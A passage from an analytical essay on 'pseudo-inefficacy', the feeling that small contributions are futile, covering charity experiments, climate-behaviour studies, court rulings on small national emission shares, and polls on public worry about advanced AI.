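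*The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) sets out two conditions for an act to be able to help in Nefsky's sense. It must still be possible that the good outcome will fail to occur partly because too few people act, and that it will occur partly because enough of them do. Asker gives the example of passengers bailing out a leaking ship with buckets. If the ship has infallible pumps that will start just in time, the passengers may be part of the reason it stays afloat, but they are not helping, because it was never going to sink. Without the pumps, each bucketful could help, even if no single one would decide the outcome.

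Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that explanations of why people should contribute are inadequate if they leave out usefulness. If the only reason to give water to wounded men in the desert were to show solidarity, people could hold up a supportive banner and keep the water.

Nefsky's account explains why bailing out a ship does not feel pointless, but it is less useful for deciding where to spend time or money. In the project that needs 51 contributors, success and failure are both possible whether p is 0.3 or 0.5, so a contribution could help in either case. The account therefore gives a reason to contribute in both cases, but it does not distinguish a contribution expected to save 80 lives from one expected to save 0.013. Asker argues, on related grounds, that the account fails a standard Nefsky sets for other theories, which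 is to give people a reason strong enough to outweigh minor inconveniences in all the cases that matter.

Nefsky thinks the obligation to contribute is "imperfect", a term from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Here it means that people must do their part often enough over time, but not at every opportunity. Someone can meet the obligation without giving up every car journey, for example.

This disagreement doesn't affect the starfish or Ofelo cases, because each throw or gift has its own recipient. It matters when many people's contributions combine. In those cases, a feeling of futility is mistaken if Kagan is right about the probabilities, but roughly accurate if Budolfson is.

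### When the size of the problem is evidence

The share of people in need that a charity reaches is a poor measure of what its help achieves, but it can be good evidence of it. If a charity reaches only a few of the people in need, the cause of the need may remain, and those it helps may soon need help again. For example, if only 2% of the people with an infectious disease are treated, they may catch it again from the other 98%, while treating nearly everyone could end the outbreak. In that case, how well the treatment works depends partly on the share of people treated. A very low share may also suggest that a charity is overstretched.

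People might also reasonably conclude that their money would do more good elsewhere. Suppose that $100 has a 50% chance of keeping a child fed for a year where a famine has overwhelmed the aid agencies, and a 90% chance in a district with a smaller shortage. A donor can value both children's lives equally and still choose the second. But the next $100 might save more lives where the need is large and hardly anyone has received help than where aid agencies have already covered the area, because the people who are easiest to save may still be waiting.

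Judging by share is therefore sensible when the share gives information about the results, but it is a mistake when the results are already known, as they were in the refugee-camp studies.

Västfjäll and colleagues tried to rule out such inferences by telling participants that they could not help the other children. But some participants may not have believed this, and even those who did might have learned something about Ofelo from the other six.

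Participants did not read how long Ofelo's food would last, but they learned that the other six children faced water-borne diseases. Anyone who assumed that the children lived near one another could infer that Ofelo drank the same water and that food alone might not keep him well. The six children's situation would then be relevant to the value of the gift, even though the gift could not help them. Because participants read only that aid for the six "may not be available", they could also reasonably wonder whether another charity could help all seven.

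Some evidence suggests that participants do not simply accept what they read in these requests. In the first Göteborg experiment, students learned that the child's life would be "changed for the better" by their gift. Yet even those who saw only one child rated their chance of making a real difference below the midpoint of the scale, on average. Their doubts were understandable, since they had little money to give. Doubting that a small gift will achieve much may be a mistake about the charity, but it is different from thinking that a life is worth less because other lives are in danger.

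Doubts like these cannot explain why pictures of sharks also lowered warm glow. In the Yemen study, Mayorga found no sign that reading about children who could not be helped raised such doubts.

An experiment could test whether people are making a reasonable inference or an error by varying where the six children live. Some participants would read that the children live in Ofelo's village, and others that they live on another continent. Everyone would then estimate how much a gift would improve Ofelo's chances of survival. Only sick children nearby are a reason to lower that estimate. If participants lowered it just as much when the children lived on another continent, they would be making the mistake that the term pseudo-inefficacy describes.

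## Climate change: individual action

People who see no point in driving less or turning down the heating are right that one household's effect on the climate is tiny. *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum, 2017) cites an estimate from a 2013 US government calculator that a set of small changes would save an American household about six tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Burning fossil fuels now releases about 38 billion tonnes a year worldwide, so the saving is roughly one part in six billion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At that rate, six tonnes warm it by about three trillionths of a degree, which is too little for any instrument to detect.

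The mistake is to conclude that the saving is worthless. Even that much warming slightly worsens conditions for billions of people over centuries, and economists try to put a price on the total. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage at about $190 per tonne, or between $120 and $340 depending on how much weight harm in the distant future receives. At the central figure, the household's saving is worth:

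6 tonnes × $190 per tonne = $1,140 a year

Few people would call a donation of $1,140 a year to strangers pointless. The estimate is uncertain, but even if it were ten times too high, the benefit would still be over $100 a year.

Six tonnes is probably an overestimate. American electricity has become cleaner since 2013, and when one household buys less fuel, the price falls very slightly and other people burn some of what it saved. Budolfson's doubts about whether one purchase ever changes production also apply to petrol. But warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, so the climate adds no further threshold.

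Small changes at home also can't solve climate change. Salomon and colleagues calculate that if every American household made them, emissions would fall by 689 million tonnes, about 2% of the global total at the time. Governments make a similar argument about their countries' shares of global emissions.

### Convincing people that their efforts are useless

In the 1960s, the psychologist Martin Seligman and colleagues found that dogs given electric shocks they could not control later stopped trying to escape. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. Salomon and colleagues applied the idea to climate change, but in their version people need not have tried and failed, as the dogs had. They may decide that their efforts are useless simply because the problem is overwhelming. This kind of helplessness is close to the slow form of pseudo-inefficacy.

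Salomon and colleagues began with a survey of 145 Americans. The more effective respondents thought individual effort was against climate change, the more strongly they intended to save energy over the next year (a correlation of 0.42). The link was weaker (a standardised coefficient of 0.18) after the researchers allowed for belief in climate change, negative feelings about it and political conservatism. The survey cannot show whether the belief in individual effort came before the intentions, because people who already hang out their washing instead of using a dryer may come to believe that it helps.

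The researchers then tried to change the belief. They gave 436 people a short science article about climate change with one of two endings. The encouraging ending described individual actions as easy and as having a strong effect on a person's own emissions. The discouraging one described them as difficult and as having almost no effect on global emissions, which invites drop-in-the-bucket thinking. Both endings could be true, because they compare the same saving with different totals. But the endings also differed in how difficult the actions seemed, which could affect people's intentions even if they didn't feel that acting was futile.

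People who read the discouraging ending rated individual action as much less effective (3.37 out of 7, compared with 4.96) and had somewhat weaker intentions to save energy (4.48, compared with 4.85; d = 0.31). They were also less inclined to see wasting energy as morally wrong. Salomon and colleagues think this explains the weaker intentions, because people are unlikely to see waste as a moral matter if it seems to harm nobody. If so, futility discourages people here by weakening their sense of duty rather than by reducing the warm glow they get from helping.

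Support for government policies hardly differed. People supported an average of 4.18 of the seven policies after the discouraging ending and 4.24 after the encouraging one. Doubting the value of one's own efforts apparently need not reduce support for laws.

The final experiment added a second survey about a week later and a control group that read the article without either ending. Of the 296 participants, 221 returned for the second survey.

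| Ending | Individual action works (1 to 7) | Intention to save energy (1 to 7) | Energy saving reported a week later (4 = normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | 3.17 | 4.25 | 4.27 |
| None | 4.01 | 4.50 | 4.42 |
| Encouraging | 5.04 | 4.80 | 4.43 |

All three groups reported using slightly less energy than normal over the following week, with the discouraged group cutting back least. Salomon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the discouraged group used more energy. The evidence for even a difference between the groups is mixed. A test of whether the three groups fell in the predicted order gives p = 0.01, but the researchers' path model gives a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 for the overall effect on behaviour. A new calculation comparing just the discouraged and control groups gives a t-value of about 1.8, a little below the usual cut-off for significance. The groups' intentions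 no longer differed reliably a week later, and nobody checked the participants' energy meters.

This is still the most direct evidence that a feeling of futility reduces individual climate action. It suggests a small effect on what people plan to do and perhaps a smaller one on what they say they did.

### Telling people that their efforts matter

If a feeling of futility holds people back, learning that their actions make a difference should encourage them to act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 ways of encouraging action on 7,624 American adults. Some participants learned how much various actions would reduce emissions, and others received information about their carbon footprints. Both raised the perceived impact of the actions, but neither strengthened people's intentions to take them. In the exercise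 that strengthened intentions most, people imagined living through a bad future that action could have prevented. This exercise did not raise perceived impact.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that correcting beliefs about efficacy is enough. Sinclair and colleagues asked about collective efficacy, or how much an action would help *if many people did it*. A person could learn that eating less meat would help enormously if millions did it, and still think that doing so themselves would make no difference.

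Adrian Camilleri and Richard Larrick tried to address this by presenting many people's combined savings. As Quist explains in *Overcoming Pseudoinefficacy with the Collective Aggregation Effect*, some participants read that one person who watched 20% less television for a week would save $0.14 and 1.19 pounds of carbon dioxide. Others read that 1,000 people doing this would save $140 and 1,190 pounds. The saving per person is the same, but participants found the second message more persuasive. Camilleri and Larrick think this is partly because larger totals make action seem more effective, and partly because people notice a large total and neglect how many people it takes to reach it.

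The second reason is a problem for anyone who wants people to judge their efforts accurately. At $190 per tonne, 1.19 pounds of carbon dioxide does about ten cents' worth of harm. Someone who dismisses that saving as trivial is roughly right, not suffering from a false sense of futility, and a message that makes it seem large would mislead them. Sinclair and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate the benefits of recycling and underestimate those of driving less, so better information should make some actions, such as recycling, seem less worthwhile.

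### The 63-country tournament

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages and exercises. The analysis included 59,440 people from 63 countries, tested between July 2022 and July 2023. Each person received one of the 11 or, in the control group, a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport. Those who used social media also said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy.

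Finally, participants could do a tedious task to have trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree for every page completed, up to eight. Participants could stop whenever they liked.

Two of the messages matter most here. The gloomy message combined alarming images with a text telling readers that anyone worried mainly about melting glaciers and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The collective-efficacy message told readers there was still time to make a difference if people came together to demand change. Its examples of success included the recovery of the ozone layer and protests in the American Midwest that led five governors to plan a charging network for electric cars.

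The gloomy message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1% (94% interval 9.8 to 14.6), more than any other intervention, but it reduced the number of trees people planted. On average, none of the 11 interventions lowered belief in climate change or support for policies, but the gloomy message lowered policy support among people whose belief was weak to moderate.

The collective-efficacy message did better on belief in climate change, which rose even among sceptics. It also raised policy support among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately, but had little effect on sceptics' support. These changes were small, as no message raised belief by more than 2.3 points out of 100 or policy support by more than 2.6. None of the messages increased tree planting.

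### Why people shared more and planted fewer trees

Sharing a post takes a few seconds and lets people express alarm, while planting trees in this experiment took patience. A message can therefore make people more worried and more eager to tell others without making them willing to do dull work.

That explains why gloom might fail to increase tree planting, but not why it reduced planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that dwelling on the consequences of climate change may have made a few trees seem futile. If so, drop-in-the-bucket thinking measurably reduced tree planting. But the researchers did not test this explanation directly, and two of their other results fit it poorly. Tree planting also fell when people wrote a letter to a child who would read it in the future, and when they saw a flier inviting people to work together. Neither was designed to make the problem look hopeless.

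Time is a simpler explanation. The messages that reduced tree planting took the longest, and people who have spent several minutes on a survey may have little patience for searching through numbers. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 messages appeared to increase planting, although some others still reduced it. The gloomy and collective-efficacy messages were not among the five. This adjustment is only suggestive, because people chose how long to spend, and slow readers may differ from those who skim. Planting also had more room to fall than to rise, since 53% of the control group completed all eight pages.

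Another possible explanation is that people who had just agreed to share a post felt they had already done enough. But people who were willing to share planted more trees than those who were not, whichever message they had seen. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because more committed people tend to do more of both.

A follow-up gives the best reason to doubt that futility was responsible. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave another task to 3,055 people from six countries who had taken part in the tournament. Participants repeatedly chose between resting for ten seconds and spending those ten seconds clicking boxes to earn more money for charity, so working took effort but no extra time. The number of boxes required ranged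 from 50% to 95% of the most they could manage. The money went to a charity that reduces carbon emissions half the time and to one that provides food the other half.

People in the control group worked more often for the food charity than for the climate charity. Those who had read the gloomy message showed no such preference, and their choices were shifted about three percentage points towards the climate charity relative to the control group. If gloom had convinced them that climate action was futile, their choices should have shifted towards the food charity. A message that made climate change feel closer to home had also reduced tree planting in the tournament, and it too increased effort for the climate charity relative to the food charity.

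The result does not settle the matter. Cutler and colleagues compared 11 messages with the control group, and the p-value for the gloomy one was 0.036. With 11 independent comparisons, there would be a 43% chance of at least one result below 0.05 even if no message worked. The gloomy message also had no consistent effect on a second measure, which estimated people's motivation from the same choices. The researchers excluded nearly half of the eligible people who reached the task, mostly for missing too many choices. The main result is also a difference between two charities, so people may have worked less for the food charity rather than more for the climate charity.

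Participants who saw the gloomy message rated how helpless they felt before and after reading it. Checking whether those who felt more helpless afterward planted fewer trees would test the futility explanation more directly, though it would still show only a correlation.

### No test with victims beyond help

None of these experiments tested pseudo-inefficacy. A test would require telling only some participants about victims of climate change who could not be helped, while keeping the benefit of acting the same for both groups. Salomon and colleagues instead changed what people believed about the benefit. The gloomy message made the whole threat look worse but did not distinguish people whom action could save from people whom it could not. Quist writes that pseudo-inefficacy "likely" discourages climate action, but describes experiments about adding up benefits. Slovic and Västfjäll named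 climate change as an application of their idea, but the studies they proposed were about humanitarian aid.

Researchers do not appear to have published such a test, and cutting emissions would be an awkward subject for one. It slightly reduces harm to everyone, so nobody is in Ofelo's position of being within reach of help while others are not. Protection against climate damage would be a better subject. Participants could decide whether to help pay for a storm shelter in one village, with half of them also reading about a neighbouring village that the sea will soon cover whatever anyone does. If the second group gave less while agreeing that the shelter would save just as many people, the cause could not be a belief that the shelter was useless, but it might be the kind of bad feeling that Västfjäll and colleagues propose. If the second group wrongly thought the shelter would save fewer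 people, that would be pseudo-inefficacy in the fullest sense.

### How common is fatalism?

Surveys show that a minority of people think it is too late to act on climate change, but the size of that minority depends on the question. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) surveyed 23,704 adults in 31 countries. Of these, 25% agreed that climate change is beyond our control and that it is too late to do anything about it, while 48% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 17% in Great Britain to 62% in India.

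In the United States, 21% agreed. Yet YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports that only 9% of Americans think it is already too late to avoid the worst effects, a weaker claim that more people should accept. The question format probably explains much of the gap. YouGov asked people to pick the statement closest to their view, while Ipsos asked whether they agreed with a single statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

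More detailed studies also find that only fairly small groups are fatalistic about climate change. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* (2026) grouped people in England aged 50 and over by their answers to several questions and classed 11.1% as aware of the risk but fatalistic. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* surveyed 1,431 Canadians, of whom 11–12% identified with the view that climate action no longer matters.

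Fatalism differs from thinking that one's own efforts are useless. A person may believe that governments could still prevent the worst while seeing no point in cycling to work. When Ipsos asked about this separately, 52% rejected the idea that there is no point in changing their behaviour because it won't make any difference. People can also be pessimistic about others without being fatalistic. Pew Research Center found in March 2026 that about six in ten Americans expected the world's countries to do too little to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Among Democrats, the share had risen from 51% in 2022 to 69%. These respondents were predicting what governments will do, and they may well be right.

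People's sense of personal responsibility is also declining. On average, 61% of people in the Ipsos survey said that individuals who fail to act now are failing future generations, but agreement had fallen since 2021 in all 26 countries with data for both years. Ipsos describes a growing sense of powerlessness. The decline could also have other causes, such as the cost of living, since about half of respondents wanted to keep energy prices low even if emissions rose.

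People may greatly overestimate how many others have given up. On average, the Canadians in the 2025 survey guessed that 42% of their compatriots thought climate action no longer mattered, more than three times the real figure. This mistake could discourage people whose efforts depend on others joining in, but correcting it might not achieve much. One message in the 63-country tournament told people how many of their compatriots considered climate change an emergency, a number people usually underestimate. It had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. However, learning that others are worried is different from learning that they haven't given up, which the tournament did not test.

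## Climate change: governments and courts

Governments often defend weak climate policies by saying that their countries emit too little to matter. Between 2007 and 2025, four courts ruled on versions of this argument and all rejected it, though the first did so by a single vote.

### American cars

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to limit greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles. Massachusetts challenged the refusal in court, along with other states, local governments and private organisations. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means facing a concrete harm that the defendant's conduct helped to cause and that winning the case would probably reduce. Rising seas threatened the Massachusetts coast, much of which the state owned. The EPA accepted that greenhouse gases cause warming, but argued that its refusal to regulate contributed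 too little to the state's losses for a court to hear the case. It added that growing emissions from countries such as China and India would probably offset any American cut.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. They first disputed that American transport's share of emissions was small. The sector emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world's total. If it had been a country, only the European Union and China would have emitted more.

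The majority also held that a step need not be large for someone to sue over it. It reasoned that agencies rarely solve huge problems at once but "whittle away at them over time", so exempting small steps from challenge would exempt most regulation. It added that a cut in American emissions would slow the growth of global emissions whatever happened in China, India or elsewhere.

This last point is a sound reply to drop-in-the-bucket thinking. If emissions elsewhere rise by three billion tonnes while American emissions fall by 100 million, the atmosphere still receives 100 million tonnes less than it otherwise would. The reply fails only if the American cut causes some of the increase. This could happen if, as the EPA had suggested it might, regulating alone weakened American efforts to persuade developing countries to act. Witnesses for Massachusetts expected American standards to reduce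 emissions elsewhere, by producing technology that other countries would then adopt. The disagreement was about how foreign governments would react, which can't be determined from the American share of emissions.

In a footnote, the majority quoted an earlier ruling that the more drastic a possible injury is, the smaller the change in its probability has to be to give someone standing to sue. This resembles the expected-value calculation for catastrophes.

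The conversion rates that apply to a household's emissions also work for a whole sector:

1.7 billion tonnes × 0.45°C per trillion tonnes ≈ 0.0008°C

1.7 billion tonnes × $190 per tonne ≈ $320 billion

One year of American transport emissions warms the planet by less than a thousandth of a degree, yet does roughly $320 billion of damage by the EPA's 2023 estimate. Vehicle standards would prevent only part of that damage, and they make cars more expensive. But even a 10% cut in these emissions would prevent about $32 billion of damage a year, so the sensible question is whether the standards are worth their cost.

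Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, presented the share as much smaller. American motor vehicles produced 6% of the world's carbon dioxide but only 4% of its greenhouse gases. The law covered only new vehicles, so the standards could affect just "a fraction of 4 percent". About 80% of emissions came from outside the United States, and Roberts thought that increases there would probably be many times larger than any American cut.

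Roberts's better objection was about proof. Massachusetts had based its case on losing particular stretches of coast. One of its witnesses expected the sea to rise by 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the model that another witness used to map the losses had an average error of about 30 centimetres. He argued that even if regulation reduced emissions, the majority had not explained why the land would then be likely to survive. He summed up the majority's view as "Every little bit helps, so Massachusetts can sue over any little bit."

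An estimate of the total benefit does not answer this argument, because a regulation could prevent billions of dollars of damage around the world and still be unlikely to save any given beach. American courts consider the plaintiff's own injury when deciding who may sue, a test poorly suited to benefits that are large in total but thinly spread. However, Roberts was discussing who may sue, and said the dissent made no judgement about how serious global warming was. His argument gives Congress or a president no reason to think that regulating cars would be pointless.

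The majority told the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, or to give a reasonable explanation for not deciding. It did not order the agency to regulate. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases do endanger the public.

### The Dutch target

The Dutch foundation Urgenda won a stronger order in 2015, when a court in The Hague told the Dutch state to cut the country's emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. An appeal court upheld the order in 2018. The state had once aimed for 30%, but after 2011 it adopted the EU's overall target of 20%. When the appeal court ruled, forecasters expected a cut of about 23%, with a range of 19% to 27%, so the immediate dispute was over a few percentage points.

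The state argued that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperatures and that the Netherlands could not solve the problem alone. The country ranked 34th out of 208 for total emissions. Of the 33 countries that emitted more, only nine also emitted more per person.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) held that a country cannot escape its share of responsibility by arguing that its emissions are relatively small and that cutting them would have little effect. The court based this on the UN climate convention of 1992, which requires every member to act according to its own responsibilities and means, and on the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect people's lives and their private and family life from serious dangers that the authorities know about.

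The appeal court had given the more practical reason that if one state could excuse itself by pointing to the others, every state could, and Urgenda could not bring them all before a Dutch court.

That is a good reason for judges to reject the excuse, but it does not show that Dutch cuts achieve anything. The state had a stronger argument on this point, which it called the waterbed effect because emissions pushed down in one place rise in another. The EU limits the total emissions of power stations and factories by issuing a fixed number of permits, which companies can trade. If a Dutch power station closes, a factory in another country can buy its unused permits and emit the same amount. The state also warned of carbon leakage, in which companies avoid strict rules by moving production abroad.

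These are claims of real inefficacy. Like AI developers' argument about their rivals, they depend on replaceability, not on the size of the Netherlands. If the waterbed effect were complete, even a very large cut would achieve nothing.

The appeal court replied that other EU countries had their own duty to cut emissions, and that there was no reason to assume they would do less than the Netherlands. Germany, France, Britain, Denmark and Sweden had done much more. This does not fully answer the argument, because someone could still buy a spare permit, even in a country with an ambitious government. A better answer is that the problem is avoidable, since the state could cut emissions outside the permit system, or the EU could cancel the spare permits. The appeal court also found that the state had not shown that carbon leakage would happen.

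The order's effect on emissions is hard to isolate. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the government was already preparing a climate law and a national climate agreement before the final ruling. The judgment increased pressure to carry them out faster and add further measures.

### One-thousandth of the world's emissions

Switzerland pointed to an even smaller share of global emissions in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, with an average age of 73, complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The government replied that the country produced only about 0.1% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and that any failure to act could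 not, on its own, have caused the women's suffering.

Switzerland produces a tenth of one per cent of the world's emissions, but it also has only about 0.11% of the world's people. If every country emitted this much, it would take a thousand countries to produce all the world's emissions, and each could truthfully say that its share was tiny. A country's share depends partly on where its borders run, which has no bearing on the harm that each tonne does.

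The women also commissioned an expert report on how much carbon dioxide humanity could still emit while keeping warming to 1.5°C. According to the report, Switzerland's plans would use 0.21% of the remaining amount, nearly twice the country's share of the world's population. The government answered that there is no established method for dividing the remaining amount between countries.

The judges called the government's position the "drop in the ocean" argument and gave two replies. First, each state has its own responsibilities, which depend on what it can do and not on what other states do. Second, the women did not have to prove that they would have escaped harm if not for the government's failures. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

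The European Court of Human Rights took this test from cases such as *O'Keeffe v. Ireland*, which concerned the state's failure to protect a schoolgirl from sexual abuse. In a case like that, proper safeguards might have prevented the harm altogether. Swiss climate policy cannot do anything similar for an elderly woman in Geneva. For 0.1% of the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, the figures are:

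38 million tonnes × 0.45°C per trillion tonnes ≈ 0.00002°C

38 million tonnes × $190 per tonne ≈ $7 billion

Eliminating those emissions would do a lot of good in total, but almost none of it would reach the women who brought the case. The case therefore has to meet the test mainly through the words "mitigating the harm", which the judges applied to a much weaker effect than in the earlier cases. They acknowledged that the causal link was "more tenuous and indirect" than with local pollution. They also rejected the complaints of four individual women, because none was affected severely enough to count as a victim, and allowed only the association's complaint to proceed.

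The judges ruled for the association, finding that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had never set a numerical limit on its total future emissions. They left the government wide discretion over how to cut emissions.

Several governments that intervened in the case objected to judges deciding such questions at all. Norway argued that climate policy should be mainly a matter for democratic politics, and Ireland warned against bypassing elected institutions. Switzerland, whose voters had recently rejected a new climate law in a referendum, agreed. This is a serious objection, but it would apply regardless of a country's share of global emissions.

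The Swiss government also used its low emissions to argue that it was already doing its fair share. This argument differs from futility because the government could make it while accepting that every tonne of emissions does harm. Similarly, a person who owes a tenth of a restaurant bill can refuse to pay half without believing that the money would be useless to the restaurant. Whether Switzerland had calculated its share correctly is a question about fairness.

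The dispute continued after the judgment. In September 2025, the association KlimaSeniorinnen was still describing Switzerland's implementation of the ruling as insufficient.

### Many contributors at once

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a non-binding advisory opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked the question in general terms, so no single country's share was at issue, and the judges said that courts would have to determine each state's responsibility case by case. But some participating states and organisations argued that it was difficult or even impossible to hold any one country responsible when so many both cause and suffer the harm.

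The judges replied that the danger comes from the sum of all emissions over time, not from any particular activity. A state's duty to prevent serious harm to the climate can therefore cover activities that would be insignificant on their own. States must also assess how the activities they allow will combine with others.

This duty would be unreasonable if each state had to guarantee the result, since none can stabilise the climate alone. The International Court of Justice avoided the problem by making it a duty of conduct. A state breaks the law if it fails to take the measures within its power, not merely because the climate keeps warming. Richer and more capable states have to do more. A state's duty therefore depends more on what it can do than on how much its efforts will change the global total.

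A country's small share of emissions becomes important again when a damaged country asks for compensation. The damaged country would have to show that another state's wrongful conduct caused the harm. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* reports that the link must be a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", a standard flexible enough to cover harm with many causes. According to Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, the judges thought that scientists could calculate one state's contribution to global emissions. Judge Nolte added in a separate declaration that science cannot determine how much of that contribution was wrongful. A country that produces 0.1% of emissions could owe very little for any one flood even if it has a full duty to cut its emissions.

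Judges in Europe and at the United Nations dealt with small shares of global emissions mainly by asking what each state owed. This approach is enough to establish a legal duty, but it does not show how much good a government's next measure will do, which is what someone who feels the effort is futile wants to know.

### The EPA revives the argument

The EPA has since returned to the argument it lost in 2007. In February 2026 it withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and repealed the vehicle standards that depended on it. Its main reason was that, in its view, the Clean Air Act does not allow it to regulate vehicles in response to global climate change. It also argued that the standards were futile, because even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate by 2100. Health and environmental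 groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington later that month.

The claim about futility depends heavily on the word "material". If American transport kept emitting at its 1999 rate for 75 years, it would add about 0.06°C of warming. That is small compared with the warming the rest of the world will cause, and its effects would be hard to detect in any one place. But at $190 of damage per tonne, those emissions would do about $24 trillion of damage. Judging them by their share of future warming is drop-in-the-bucket thinking, unless the law requires a regulation to have a noticeable effect on the whole problem.

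The EPA could reasonably object that the $190 figure is uncertain, that no realistic standard would eliminate all of these emissions, and that buyers pay more for cleaner cars. These arguments about costs and benefits might justify weaker standards or none, but to decide that, someone has to compare the damage prevented with the cost of preventing it. Someone who only points out that the planet would still warm has not made that comparison.

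### An argument is not a feeling

Pseudo-inefficacy is a feeling, and the court cases record only what governments argued. A feeling of futility influences a decision by weakening the motivation to act, whereas a government can argue futility afterwards to defend a decision that officials made because of cost, ideology or pressure from voters. Lawyers also have a duty to present any argument that might win, whether or not their clients believe it.

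The governments' other actions suggest that they did not regard their own cuts as useless. In 2003, the EPA refused to regulate cars, but it agreed that the country had to address climate change and strongly supported voluntary programmes to reduce emissions. David Tatel, a judge in the lower court, remarked that the agency would hardly bother with such programmes if it thought that cuts had no discernible effect. The U.S. Supreme Court majority quoted this with approval.

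The Dutch state accepted that it had to help reduce global emissions, and planned to cut its own by 49% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. Switzerland intended to reach net zero by 2050. A government that believed its emissions made no difference would have little reason to plan to eliminate them, except perhaps to protect its reputation. These disputes seem to be more about how fast to act, what to spend and who should decide than about whether one country's emissions matter.

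The EPA's other reasons in 2003 were that it lacked the legal authority, that the science was uncertain, that regulating cars alone was piecemeal, and that doing so might interfere with the president's diplomacy. Any of these could have been the real motive, so again there is no need to assume that a feeling of futility influenced anyone.

A government can also hold back without making any mistake about what its cuts achieve. Suppose that Switzerland could prevent a tonne of emissions for $50, and that this would avoid $190 of damage worldwide. If the damage fell evenly on everyone alive, the Swiss would receive about 0.11% of the benefit:

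0.0011 × $190 ≈ $0.21

The world as a whole would gain $140, but Switzerland would lose almost all of its $50. A government that cares only about its own citizens would be right to think that the cut does very little for them. As in Eiseley's starfish story, the government and its critics may disagree only about goals.

Officials who underestimate the value of cutting a tonne of emissions might change their policy if they had better information about the damage each tonne does. Officials who know the value but count only the benefits at home would need some assurance that other countries will make cuts too, since those cuts would protect their own citizens. The women in the Swiss case argued that one state's efforts help create the trust that other states need before they act. If so, a small country's policy may matter more for its influence on other countries than for its effect on its own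 emissions, but courts have little evidence about how large that influence is.

### Do officials misjudge scale?

Researchers know much less about officials than about donors. Västfjäll studied mainly individual giving, and his Swedish project left open whether pseudo-inefficacy also occurs in organisations that allocate help. Officials spend other people's money and may never expect a warm glow from it, which would remove one of the feelings the theory depends on. But officials are often responsible for a whole problem, so they may be more likely than donors to see anything less than a solution as a failure.

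Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell found a related weakness in officials. When they asked US federal policymakers to assess programmes with different impacts, the policymakers gave only a little weight to the size of the impact. They became more sensitive to it when they saw programmes side by side, or when the researchers told them the cost per person helped. Comparing appeals had the same effect in the polar bear experiment.

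Insensitivity to scale and a feeling of futility can have opposite effects. Someone who is insensitive to scale values helping 1,000 people almost as much as helping 10,000, which favours the smaller programme. A feeling of futility would make that programme look worthless because millions would still need help. The same official could respond in both ways at different times, depending on whether a briefing gives the number of people helped or their share of everyone in need.

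The officials in this research judged the value of programmes and were not told about people who could not be helped. The results therefore give a reason to doubt that expertise protects officials from errors about scale, but no direct evidence that pseudo-inefficacy makes them hold back. The results also suggest that requiring ministries to state the benefit and cost of each measure could help, because officials could then compare those instead of the size of the problem. For a climate measure, they could compare the damage prevented per tonne of emissions cut, which is the same whether the country produces 0.1% or 30% of the world's emissions.

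## AI risk: what individuals feel they can do

A household can roughly estimate how much good it does by burning less fuel. Someone who fears that advanced AI could escape human control, or help people cause a catastrophe, has no similar estimate for writing to a legislator, joining a protest or giving to a campaign, and such acts can easily feel pointless. American surveys from 2025 and 2026 show widespread worry about AI, little sense of control over it, and a common belief that companies will build the systems people fear. They do not show that a feeling of futility keeps worried people from acting.

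### Worry, control and inevitability

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about 25% thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) thought the pace was too fast.

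How much worry about extinction people report depends heavily on the wording of the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility, so asking whether extinction is likely sets a stricter test. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

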